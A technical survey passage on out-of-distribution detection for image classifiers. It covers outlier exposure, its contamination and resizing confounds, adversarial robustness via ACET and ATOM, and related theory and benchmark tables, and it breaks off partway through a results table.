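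Contamination spread evenly across classes is therefore fairly harmless, because it lowers the scores of all in-distribution images slightly and hardly changes the ranking. Uneven contamination can make a detector repeatedly flag one class, and the usual measures may not reveal it. FPR95 is measured at a threshold where the detector flags 5% of in-distribution images. In a set of 100 equal classes, each class is only 1% of those images, so the detector could flag every image in one class and stay within the 5%.

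This calculation assumes an ideal classifier and stray pictures that are indistinguishable from genuine ones. If the stray pictures differ technically, for example because they were shrunk with different software, the network can keep both parts of the loss low by learning that difference. The contamination then lowers confidence only a little, but training favors a network that relies on the technical difference rather than on what the picture shows.

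### OpenImages against Tiny Images

Meinke and colleagues trained OE classifiers with each of the two outlier sets. The table gives the clean AUC, with an ordinary classifier for comparison.

| In-distribution set | OOD inputs | No outliers | OpenImages | Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.8% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 93.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
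| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 76.4% | 100.0% | 97.4% |

On the near sets, where the detector has to tell one CIFAR set from the other, training on Tiny Images adds about six points and training on OpenImages adds almost nothing. The two work about equally well when the detector has to tell house numbers from CIFAR-100, even though house numbers look unlike most pictures in either collection. But to separate one kind of small object photograph from another, the network apparently needs outliers that are also small object photographs.

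Tiny Images supplies those. The CIFAR-100 test images come from the same collection, so the outliers probably include many other pictures of the same subjects, even with all CIFAR images removed. The 96.1% therefore overstates how well OE would do against near inputs that nobody anticipated. The 91.1% with OpenImages may be a better estimate, and it is barely above the score without outliers.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the dependence on resemblance into a formula. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability,

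loss on future inputs ≤ lowest achievable loss on the training distributions + λ · L · W + terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/√m

Here n is the number of in-distribution training images and m is the number of outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the outliers and the OOD inputs the detector receives in use. This is the smallest average distance that pictures from one distribution must move to turn that distribution into the other. L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as a picture moves. Adding outliers from the same source shrinks the last term but doesn't change W.

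The bound limits how bad detection can get, so detection can be poor when W is large, but it doesn't have to be. For example, OE detects images of house numbers well, even though they are far from any collection of natural photographs.

### Does the network recognise the subject or the resizing?

The perfect score on LSUN classrooms with OpenImages is suspicious. An ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier detects these classrooms less well than the CIFAR-10 pictures, but after training on OpenImages it separates them without error, while its score on CIFAR-10 stays the same. OpenImages may contain many rooms, or the network may have learned to recognise traces of how a picture was shrunk.

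Software that shrinks images leaves such traces. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one pixel from each patch and discards the rest, which produces jagged edges. Bicubic interpolation gives a smoother result because it computes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) notes that these artifacts were one reason the creators of SCOOD, another detection benchmark, rebuilt their test sets from scratch, though nobody had isolated the effect of resizing.

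The traces can reveal a picture's source. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers trained networks to tell which web collection a picture came from. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original, which left mainly the distortion from resizing. One network identified the source of 84.2% of normal pictures and 88.5% of these residues.

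Further results from Meinke and colleagues fit the same explanation. The table shows clean AUCs for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

| OOD inputs | No outliers | OE with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN classrooms | 76.4% | 100.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| OpenImages test pictures | 75.5% | 99.6% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| LSUN crops | 84.5% | 94.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 79.4% | 88.3% |
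| LSUN_resize | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| Tiny Images | 79.7% | 80.2% |

Four of these sets consist of shrunken scenes, and without outliers all four are about equally hard. After training on OpenImages, the classifier detects two of them almost perfectly but reaches only 88% on LSUN_resize and iSUN. The subjects of the images don't obviously explain this gap, but the processing probably differs, because LSUN_resize and iSUN are distributed as small images, while researchers shrink the other sets themselves. Processing also seems to matter for Tiny Images. They are as varied as OpenImages but were processed in the same way as CIFAR, and training on OpenImages hardly helps the classifier detect them.

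Results from the binary discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on OpenImages support the same conclusion. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted none of 10,000 OpenImages test photographs, but 66% of Tiny Images and 84% of CIFAR-100 images. Some of the OpenImages photographs must show cars, dogs or other CIFAR-10 subjects, so a discriminator that relied on subject alone would have accepted at least a few.

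This doesn't prove that resizing is the cause. CIFAR pictures usually show a single object that fills the frame, whereas many OpenImages photographs show whole scenes, and a network could learn that difference too. Traces of JPEG compression seem a less likely cause. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and when a photograph about 1,000 pixels across is shrunk to 32, each new pixel spans the width of roughly four blocks, so little of their pattern should survive. Compression does mislead detectors that work on larger pictures. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that detectors of AI-generated images had partly learned to detect compression and image size, and that they withstood compression much better once the real and generated training pictures matched in both.

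The same problem can arise with text. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a network may learn to spot outliers by easy cues, which lowers the loss but produces a weaker detector. For one language model, they converted the outlier text to lower case and removed characters that never occur in the familiar text. The equivalent for images would be to process the familiar and outlier pictures in the same way. Until someone repeats the OpenImages experiments like this, the near-perfect scores on classrooms, scenes and textures are weak evidence that OE recognises unfamiliar subjects. An attacker could also easily erase a cue made of tiny pixel differences.

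### How many outliers are enough?

A detector can be trained on fewer outliers than the size of these collections suggests. In their fine-tuning experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of Tiny Images, and cutting the number to 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, made a negligible difference.

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scored about 17% in their tests. Ten outlier classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, after which further classes barely helped. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were hardly any use as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

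This agrees with the bound from Wang and colleagues. Once there are enough outliers to represent their source well, adding more reduces a term that is already small. Only a different or more varied source can bring the training outliers closer to those the detector meets later. An operator protecting a particular system would probably do better to gather a few thousand pictures of the outliers it is likely to receive than to add another million from the web.

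Training on outliers that are too similar to the familiar classes can also make detection worse on some inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on plain noise. ATOM extends this idea by selecting hard outliers throughout training.

### Getting more from the same outliers

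Several methods alter or replace the outliers to cover the space between outliers and the familiar classes. Shen and colleagues compared some of these methods under one protocol. They used Tiny ImageNet as outliers for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-21K-P, a large ImageNet collection, as outliers for the full ImageNet.

MixOE blends an in-distribution image with an outlier pixel by pixel and mixes their targets in the same proportion. In a ten-class problem, an equal blend of a cat and an outlier gets a target of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for every other class. This trains the classifier to become gradually less confident as an image moves away from its classes. In tests by Shen and colleagues, MixOE barely improved detection over OE on CIFAR-10 (an FPR95 of 13.6% against 13.8%) and worsened it on ImageNet (70.1% against 61.9%). Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved more clearly, from 94.5%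 to 95.0%.

DivOE instead extrapolates from the outliers. It perturbs them adversarially to increase the loss, so the classifier trains on outliers it currently handles badly. Its FPR95 was 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on ImageNet, about two points lower than OE's on both. ACET perturbs outliers in a similar way, but to make the detector robust to attack.

Wang and colleagues start from their bound. If the distance W between the outliers and the real OOD inputs is the problem, one can train on the worst distribution within some distance ρ of the outliers. When W is larger than ρ, the closest distribution in that region is at most W − ρ away from the real inputs. Searching over all distributions is impossible, but a known theorem turns the search into a separate problem for each outlier z:

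find the z′ that maximises (outlier loss at z′) − γ · (distance from z to z′)

The number γ is a price for moving away from the original. Their method, distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), carries out this search on the network's internal features instead of on pixels:

1. Add a small random shift to the features of each outlier.
2. Improve the shift over several gradient steps, so that the loss rises by more than the price of the distance.
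3. Raise γ if the shifts are on average longer than ρ, and lower it if they are shorter.
4. Update the network on the shifted features together with the in-distribution images.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, DAL reduced the average FPR95 by between 2.0 and 13.5 percentage points compared with OE. Its theory guarantees full protection only if ρ is at least as large as W, and nobody knows W for future inputs. DAL also searches among features that may not correspond to any real picture. Its measured gains are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

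Synthetic outliers remove the need to collect real ones. Crude ones fail. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD inputs no better than before. They had somewhat more success with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose image generator trains alongside the classifier and produces examples near the edge of the familiar classes. The clean AUC rose from 88.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% for CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the same networks on real outliers then raised it to 97.2% and 77.9%.

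Those results date from 2018, and image generators have improved a lot since. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) generated images close to CIFAR-100 and concluded that they were useful both as test images and as training outliers. DREAM-OOD makes photorealistic outliers with a diffusion model, the technique behind many current image generators. RODEO generates outliers for training against attacks. The 2018 finding that real outliers work better than synthetic ones therefore applies to the GANs of the time and may not hold for newer generators.

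### Do outliers still help pretrained networks?

Detectors that work on an existing classifier need no outliers and no retraining, but greater classifier accuracy alone does not make OE unnecessary. Across the 56 ImageNet classifiers that Krumpl and colleagues tested, average detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard network, and then declined slightly. Training techniques such as blending pictures together raised accuracy but made the scores of familiar and OOD images overlap more.

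Real outliers still help, and they help more when the network can adapt to them. Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained ImageNet network and trained only RecOE's two low-dimensional spaces, which gave an FPR95 of 46.8% and a clean AUC of 88.2%, compared with 49.5% and 88.1% for Mahalanobis++ on the same network. Fine-tuning the whole network with outliers improved RecOE's results to 36.3% and 91.1%, but each epoch took almost ten times as long to train.

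The advantage is confined to near inputs, as separate tests of the fully fine-tuned version show (all figures are FPR95):

| Method | Outliers | Near OOD inputs | Far OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | none | 71.2% | 27.9% |
| RecOE | ImageNet-21K-P | 41.2% | 31.5% |

On far inputs, the method without outliers is slightly better. This is the reverse of the CIFAR results with OpenImages, where outliers helped greatly with far inputs and hardly at all with near ones. The difference makes sense if outliers help most with inputs that resemble them, because ImageNet-21K-P contains many categories similar to the thousand training classes. Common near test sets for ImageNet, such as SSB-hard, also draw on the wider ImageNet collection, so part of the gain on near inputs may again come from a shared source. Both studies used ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters and is small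 by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain whether the gain would hold in much larger models trained on far more varied pictures.

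## Why does outlier exposure fail under attack, and how does ACET respond?

An OE classifier that rejects almost all unfamiliar images may accept almost all of them after small changes to their pixels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), who introduced ATOM, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE on Tiny Images. Its FPR95 averaged 3.66% on house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. When they attacked the same OOD inputs with 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255, the FPR95 rose to 99.94% and the AUC fell from 98.8% to 0.3%.

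Smaller changes do nearly as much damage. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked another OE classifier for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01. Its AUC fell from 97.6% to 3.7% on house numbers and from 92.4% to 11.0% on CIFAR-100. In one example, the classifier's confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, was appropriately low but became very high after a barely visible change.

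How badly outlier exposure fails under attack depends somewhat on the training outliers. When Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with crops of shrunken ImageNet pictures, the AUC under attack rose from 0.3% to 43.9%. The FPR95 was still 91.3%, so the improvement would have made little practical difference.

### What the outlier loss leaves open

Because OE's loss covers only the sampled outliers, the prediction can be perfectly uniform at an outlier and still change steeply in some direction.

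A rough calculation shows how little steepness an attacker needs. Suppose a ten-class classifier is completely unsure about an image, with a confidence of 10%. To reach 95%, one logit has to exceed the other nine by ln(9 · 0.95 / 0.05), or about 5.1. Let gᵢ be the rate at which this gap grows with pixel value i. If the gap is roughly linear within the ball, the best attack moves every value by ε in the helpful direction, which widens the gap by

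ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|)

At a radius of 8/255, an average |gᵢ| of 0.053 is enough. Changing a single pixel value from black to white would move the gap by only about 0.05, but 3,072 small contributions add up when they all move the gap in the same direction. If each value moved up or down by ε at random, most contributions would cancel, and the gap would typically change by about 0.09.

This is why a detector can look reliable on many unperturbed inputs and still fail under attack. It also suggests that collecting more outliers won't help much, because ordinary pictures almost never differ from one another in the direction an attacker would choose. Attacks can succeed even when the inputs are random pixels. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, found that an OE classifier separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise with an AUC of 98.8%.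 When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the version that made the classifier most confident, the AUC was 0.0%.

Adversarial training on familiar images also leaves a classifier vulnerable to attacks that start from outliers, because it covers only small changes to the familiar images. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been trained on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They could force a chosen label in 22.9% of cases when starting from a CIFAR-10 image and in 87.9% when starting from random noise.

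### Why ReLU networks are confident far from the data

Hein and colleagues developed ACET after studying a different failure, which occurs far from the training data. They proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%, even if the network has convolutions and the usual pooling layers.

1. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is settled which units are on, the whole network is an affine function, with logits fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own vectors vₖ and constants aₖ.
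2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, and follow the ray αx outwards from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in one region for ever, and that region must be unbounded.
3. In that last region, each logit is α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and the constants stop mattering.

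Inserting these logits into the softmax function gives

p(k | αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α · (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aⱼ − aₖ)), summed over all classes j other than k

Every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 100%. For example, suppose vₖ · x is 0.1 higher for one of ten classes than for the rest, and ignore the constants. The confidence is then 11% at α = 1 and 99.96% at α = 100.

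The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical vectors vₖ in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a trained network. It applies to "almost any" input, excluding only the rare inputs where two classes tie exactly.

Dividing all logits by a temperature of 1,000 does not remove the effect, because making α roughly a thousand times larger restores it. More elaborate measures of uncertainty have a related weakness. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several of them, including some that combine multiple ReLU networks, also approach a fixed value as inputs move far from the data.

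Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each training point contributes to the logits by an amount that fades with distance, so far from all the training points the logits approach zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and Hein later gave a ReLU classifier the same property by combining it with a model of where the data lie.

Many newer networks also fall outside the theorem because they use smooth activations or normalise their internal values. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the result does not automatically carry over to smooth activations, although the network they tested with GELU, a smooth activation, also diverged far from its data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer-normalisation step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained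 network bounded at any distance. But bounded outputs can still give high confidence. If one logit levels off at 10 and nine others at 0, the confidence is 99.96%.

### How far the theorem matters for images

The theorem does not explain OE's collapse under attack, because it concerns inputs multiplied by an arbitrarily large number, while the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. A network's confidence can level off far from the data and still change sharply around an outlier, or it can be flat around every outlier and grow much further out. Fixing one failure therefore does not fix the other, although both arise because training does not constrain the network where it has no data.

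The theorem matters more for quantities with no upper limit, such as time, than for pixel values. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that predictions reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last observed data.

Scaling can nevertheless produce valid images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1, and the classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum, so the images are mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. They look nothing like a photograph of an animal or a vehicle.

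### ACET: training on the worst point in the ball

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) closes the gap that OE leaves around each outlier. Hein and colleagues took CEDA's penalty on the logarithm of the confidence and replaced its value at the outlier z with its maximum over the ball around z:

loss = average over in-distribution images (x, y) of [ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ · average over outliers z of [ max ln maxₖ p(k | u) ], with the first maximum over all u in B(z, ε)

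Suppose the confidence is 10% at z but 90% at a point u in the ball. CEDA's loss at z is ln 0.10 ≈ −2.30, the lowest possible value for ten classes, so training cannot reduce it further. ACET's loss is at least ln 0.90 ≈ −0.11, so training has to lower the confidence at u to reduce it.

The exact maximum is out of reach, so ACET searches for it with PGD. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled in-distribution images and a batch of outliers. Hein and colleagues used equal numbers, with λ = 1.
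2. Keep the network's weights fixed and run PGD from each outlier to raise the confidence. The original settings were 40 steps of size 0.0075 within a radius of 0.3.
3. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the in-distribution images and the logarithm of the confidence at each point u that PGD found.
4. Treat each u as a fixed image, compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

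The next training step needs a new search, because the update has changed where the network is confident. In the original settings, the search takes 40 steps of 0.0075, which add up to 0.3, just enough to move a pixel value from the centre of the ball to its edge.

The search slows training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so every outlier takes 41 such pairs of passes instead of one. With equal numbers of outliers and familiar images, a training step takes about 21 times as much computation as in CEDA. Chen and colleagues reduced the search to five steps and applied it to only half of the outliers. ACET still took 17 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 5 hours for OE and 2.5 for an ordinary classifier.

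The radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Chen and colleagues used. Hein and colleagues could use such a large radius because their outliers were smoothed noise, and a ball around noise practically never contains a real photograph. A ball that large around a photograph of a wolf might contain an image that passes for a dog. The outlier loss would then push the network towards low confidence on an image that the classification loss trains it to recognise. Later versions of ACET with natural outliers therefore use much smaller balls.

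### The original experiments

Hein and colleagues trained ordinary, CEDA and ACET classifiers on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For outliers, CEDA and ACET used the same kind of noise. To test the classifiers, the researchers attacked new noise images at the radius used in training, but with 200 PGD steps instead of 40. The table gives each classifier's average confidence on the attacked noise and its classification error on normal test images. The ideal confidence is 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the other datasets.

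| In-distribution set | Attacked noise: ordinary | Attacked noise: CEDA | Attacked noise: ACET | Error: ordinary | Error: CEDA | Error: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

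Comparing ACET with CEDA isolates the effect of the search. On unattacked noise, both reached the ideal confidence on all four sets. Under attack, CEDA was almost as overconfident as the ordinary classifier on three of them, while ACET stayed close to the ideal. On the fourth, MNIST, CEDA was robust to the attack without having been trained for it. The classification errors differ by less than a percentage point, so ACET gained robustness around noise with almost no loss of accuracy.

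These results are impressive but narrow, because Hein and colleagues generated the test noise the same way as the training noise and did not attack photographs from other image sets. Even without an attack, training on noise improved detection for only some of those image sets. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, ACET raised the clean AUC on house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%, but the AUC on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 85%.

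ACET also lowered confidence on attacked familiar images, though it never trained on them. At a radius of 0.1, the average confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 100% to 63%. That was not enough to detect them, as the AUC for separating them from normal CIFAR-10 images was 51%, about the same as guessing.

ACET also gives some protection on photographs when it is trained with photographs as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it on Tiny Images for their 2020 comparison with OE. At a radius of 0.01, the AAUC of the CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.0% on house numbers and 74.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 11.0% for OE. But robustness seems to lower classification accuracy more when the outliers are natural images. Accuracy was 89.3% for ACET and 90.7% for OE, and Chen and colleagues found a larger difference at 8/255, with 91.5% for ACET and 94.8% for OE. ACET also did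 worse against later attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 above 60% for ACET on CIFAR-10.

### ACET far from the data

An ACET classifier is still a ReLU network, so the theorem also applies to it. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test to see how much an image must now be scaled before the classifier becomes highly confident. The first two columns give the median scaling factor at which noise images reach 99.9% confidence. The last two give the share of these scaled images that keep more than 95% confidence after clipping to valid pixel values.

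| In-distribution set | Factor: ordinary | Factor: ACET | After clipping: ordinary | After clipping: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 · 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET delays the high confidence on three of the four sets but never removes it, and for CIFAR-100 the median factor does not change. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could solve this part of the problem. The clipped results matter more for actual images, and in those ACET helps greatly except on SVHN, where half the images still get high confidence.

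### Why adversarial training gives no guarantee

ACET's loss uses the maximum confidence in the ball, but training uses the highest confidence PGD finds, which may be lower. Lowering confidence at the point PGD found does not limit it at points PGD missed. If PGD stops at a point with 15% confidence while another point in the ball reaches 90%, the training step targets only the first point.

A network can reduce this approximate loss in two ways. Its confidence can become low throughout the ball, as intended, or its output can become flat around the starting point, so that PGD has no gradient to follow. Both give an equally low loss. ReLU networks can easily become flat because a unit with a negative input outputs zero and passes no gradient back. If every unit in a layer has a negative input, the gradient at the image is exactly zero.

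Bitterwolf and colleagues met this problem when they tested detectors. They used 500 attack steps and five restarts, and also tried transfer attacks, which test one network on perturbed images made for another. They report that without the transfer attacks they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods, and that their estimates may still be too high.

The original ACET results show signs of the same difficulty. On CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues observed that an attack on a noise image either raised the classifier's confidence to 100% or had no effect. ACET's average confidence of 1.3% therefore probably reflects complete success on about three images in a thousand and no change on the rest. We would expect this pattern if PGD usually starts where the confidence is flat, so a better search might succeed more often. Meinke and Hein searched around uniform noise images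 with 500 steps and 50 restarts, though they used balls of a different shape and trained ACET on Tiny Images. For 3.5% of the noise images, they found a version that made the CIFAR-100 classifier more confident than a typical in-distribution image did.

Even a perfect search during training would establish low confidence only in the balls around the training outliers, while a deployed detector receives new inputs with balls of their own. A guarantee needs a proven upper bound on the confidence around each new input, and nothing in ACET's loss keeps such bounds low. When Bitterwolf and colleagues computed these bounds by interval bound propagation for the ACET classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the GAUC was 0.0% on every test set, including uniform noise, on which their strongest attacks had left an AAUC of 98.9%.

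## What does ATOM add by selecting hard outliers?

ACET perturbs its outliers but draws them at random. ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) also chooses which outliers to train on. Chen and colleagues argue that most randomly drawn outliers are too easy to be useful because they lie far from the boundary between accepted and flagged inputs. Training on them leaves the boundary loose, so a small change to an OOD input can get it accepted. ATOM therefore selects outliers closer to the boundary.

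### Why easy outliers have little effect

ATOM gives the classifier an extra "outlier" class, K+1, and flags an input when the probability of this class reaches a threshold. For an outlier z, the loss is −ln p(K+1 | z), and its gradient with respect to the outlier logit is p(K+1 | z) − 1. If the network gives the extra class a probability of 0.99 for one outlier and 0.30 for another, the losses are 0.01 and 1.20. The gradients are −0.01 and −0.70, so training on a batch full of outliers like the first hardly changes the network.

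To check how common such outliers are, Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed, randomly drawn Tiny Images and scored 400,000 outliers every ten epochs. Outliers with a probability close to 1 soon dominated the sample, and their share grew as training went on.

### The objective and the selection algorithm

ATOM minimises

loss = average over in-distribution images (x, y) of [ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ · average over selected outliers z of [ max −ln p(K+1 | u) ], with the maximum over all u in B(z, ε)

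and λ = 1. ACET pushes down the largest class probability in the ball, whereas ATOM pushes up the probability of the extra class. The formula perturbs every outlier, but in practice ATOM attacks half of each minibatch and leaves the other half clean, so that the detector also works on unperturbed inputs. A batch has 64 in-distribution images and 128 outliers. PGD attacks 64 of the outliers from a random starting point, with five steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255.

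Before each epoch, ATOM selects its outliers as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the outlier collection.
2. Compute the outlier probability of each with the current network.
3. Sort them from the lowest probability (most familiar-looking) to the highest.
4. Skip the first q · 400,000 images.
5. Train on the next 100,000 for one epoch.

For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so ATOM skips the first 50,000 images and trains on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5, so it skips the first 200,000 images. The term "hard outliers" fits the CIFAR-100 setting only loosely, because all the selected images come from the easier half of the ranking.

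ATOM ranks outliers by their unperturbed images. An easy outlier may become hard once PGD has altered it, so the ranking is only a rough guide for the half of the batch that ATOM attacks. Ranking attacked images would take far more computation, whereas scoring unperturbed ones needs only one forward pass per image. Training ATOM took 21 hours, compared with 17 for ACET.

### Why ATOM skips the hardest outliers

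Even without the CIFAR images, Tiny Images contains pictures of cats, trucks and other familiar classes, and these rank near the top. Suppose 1% of the 400,000 candidates, or 4,000 images, show familiar classes and all of them rank first. A random selection of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, while selecting the 100,000 hardest outliers (q = 0) would include all 4,000. Skipping the first 50,000 candidates would remove this contamination.

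The best value of q varied with the outlier collection, as this explanation predicts. For a classifier of house numbers, which have little in common with Tiny Images, q = 0 worked best. This value also worked best for all three classifiers when the outliers came from ImageNet-RC, a set of random 32-by-32-pixel crops from shrunken ImageNet pictures. A crop often cuts off most of the object, so few of these outliers show a complete cat or truck. Ming, Fan and Li (2022) found the same in *POEM* without adversarial training. With ImageNet-RC as outliers for CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 4.4% for q = 0 and 7.2% for q = 0.125.

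The right q therefore depends on how many in-distribution images the collection contains, which an operator rarely knows. Chen and colleagues tried five values on 10,000 held-out Tiny Images and kept the one with the lowest average FPR95. Other work addresses this contamination more directly. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) replaces OE's outlier loss with a polynomial approximation whose strength can be adjusted, so that training tolerates in-distribution images among the outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes earlier methods that cluster unlabelled images and pick out those likely to be in-distribution.

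### The Gaussian analysis

Chen and colleagues also proved that selection can help in a much simpler problem. In-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and the detector accepts every input within a radius r of some centre u. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from the Gaussian lie about σ√d from μ, so a ball around μ of radius σ√d + σγ, where γ sets the margin, contains almost all of them.

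Changing each coordinate by up to ε moves an input by at most ε√d. The OOD inputs may follow any distribution, as long as only a small share of them lies within

τ = σ√d + σγ + ε√d

of μ. A detector centred on μ then accepts at most that share, even under attack. It wrongly flags at most exp(−cγ²) of the in-distribution inputs, where c is a constant.

The hard part is locating μ. The average of n in-distribution samples is typically off by σ√(d/n), and the detector can tolerate an error on the order of σγ, so it needs on the order of d/γ² samples. Outliers can replace some of these samples. Suppose the outliers lie on a sphere centred on μ. A slightly smaller ball centred on μ contains none of them, but if the ball moves off centre, some fall inside. The detector can therefore start from a rough estimate of μ and move the ball until it contains as few perturbed outliers as possible. This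 reduces the number of in-distribution samples needed to the order of d/γ⁴.

Now suppose that only a small share ν of the outliers lies on the sphere, an equal share consists of stray in-distribution inputs, and the rest lies very far away. The distant outliers fall outside every plausible ball, so they don't help the detector choose between centres. The stray inputs count against the correct centre because they fall inside its ball. Selection solves both problems by keeping only outliers whose distance from the rough centre is between two limits, a and b. The lower limit removes the stray inputs, as ATOM's skipping step does, and the upper limit removes the distant outliers. With suitable limits, the detector again needs only about d/γ⁴ in-distribution samples.

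The theorem allows fewer in-distribution samples but requires many outliers, a number that grows like exp(Cγ⁴)/ν² for some large constant C. In the paper's example, γ is d^(1/8), which cuts the in-distribution samples from the order of d^(3/4) to √d. For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072, so this is a drop from about 413 samples to 55, ignoring constants. But γ⁴ is then also about 55, so even with C = 1 the theorem requires roughly 10²⁴ outliers. If the useful outliers cover the sphere evenly, the number is much smaller, of the order of d/(γ²ν²).

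The theorem also covers only very small attacks. It assumes that σ²γ² is at least C · ε · σₒ · d, where ε is the attack radius, σₒ√d is the radius of the sphere and σₒ is larger than σ. With the same γ, C = 1 and σ = 0.25, which is close to the spread of CIFAR pixel values, ε has to be below 0.0006. The attack radius in the experiments is about fifty times larger. The proof concerns balls around a single Gaussian, not neural networks trained with PGD, and the required margin excludes most near OOD inputs. The theorem makes the idea of selecting outliers by difficulty more plausible, but it does not guarantee anything about a trained ATOM network.

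### Results on clean, corrupted and attacked inputs

Chen and colleagues tested each detector on six OOD sets: house numbers, textures, Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN. They used these in four ways:

- **Clean:** the images are unperturbed.
- **Corrupted:** the attacker makes 75 versions of each image, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital effects at five strengths, and keeps the most familiar-looking one. This needs only the detector's output.
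- **Attacked:** PGD changes the pixels within a radius of 8/255, in 40 steps of 1/255 from a random start.
- **Combined:** the attacker first picks the most familiar-looking corruption and then runs PGD on it.

The table gives the FPR95 for DenseNet classifiers, a standard convolutional design, trained with Tiny Images as outliers. The AUC is in brackets.

| In-distribution set | Test | OE | ACET | ATOM |
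|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 3.66% (98.82%) | 12.28% (97.67%) | 1.69% (99.20%) |
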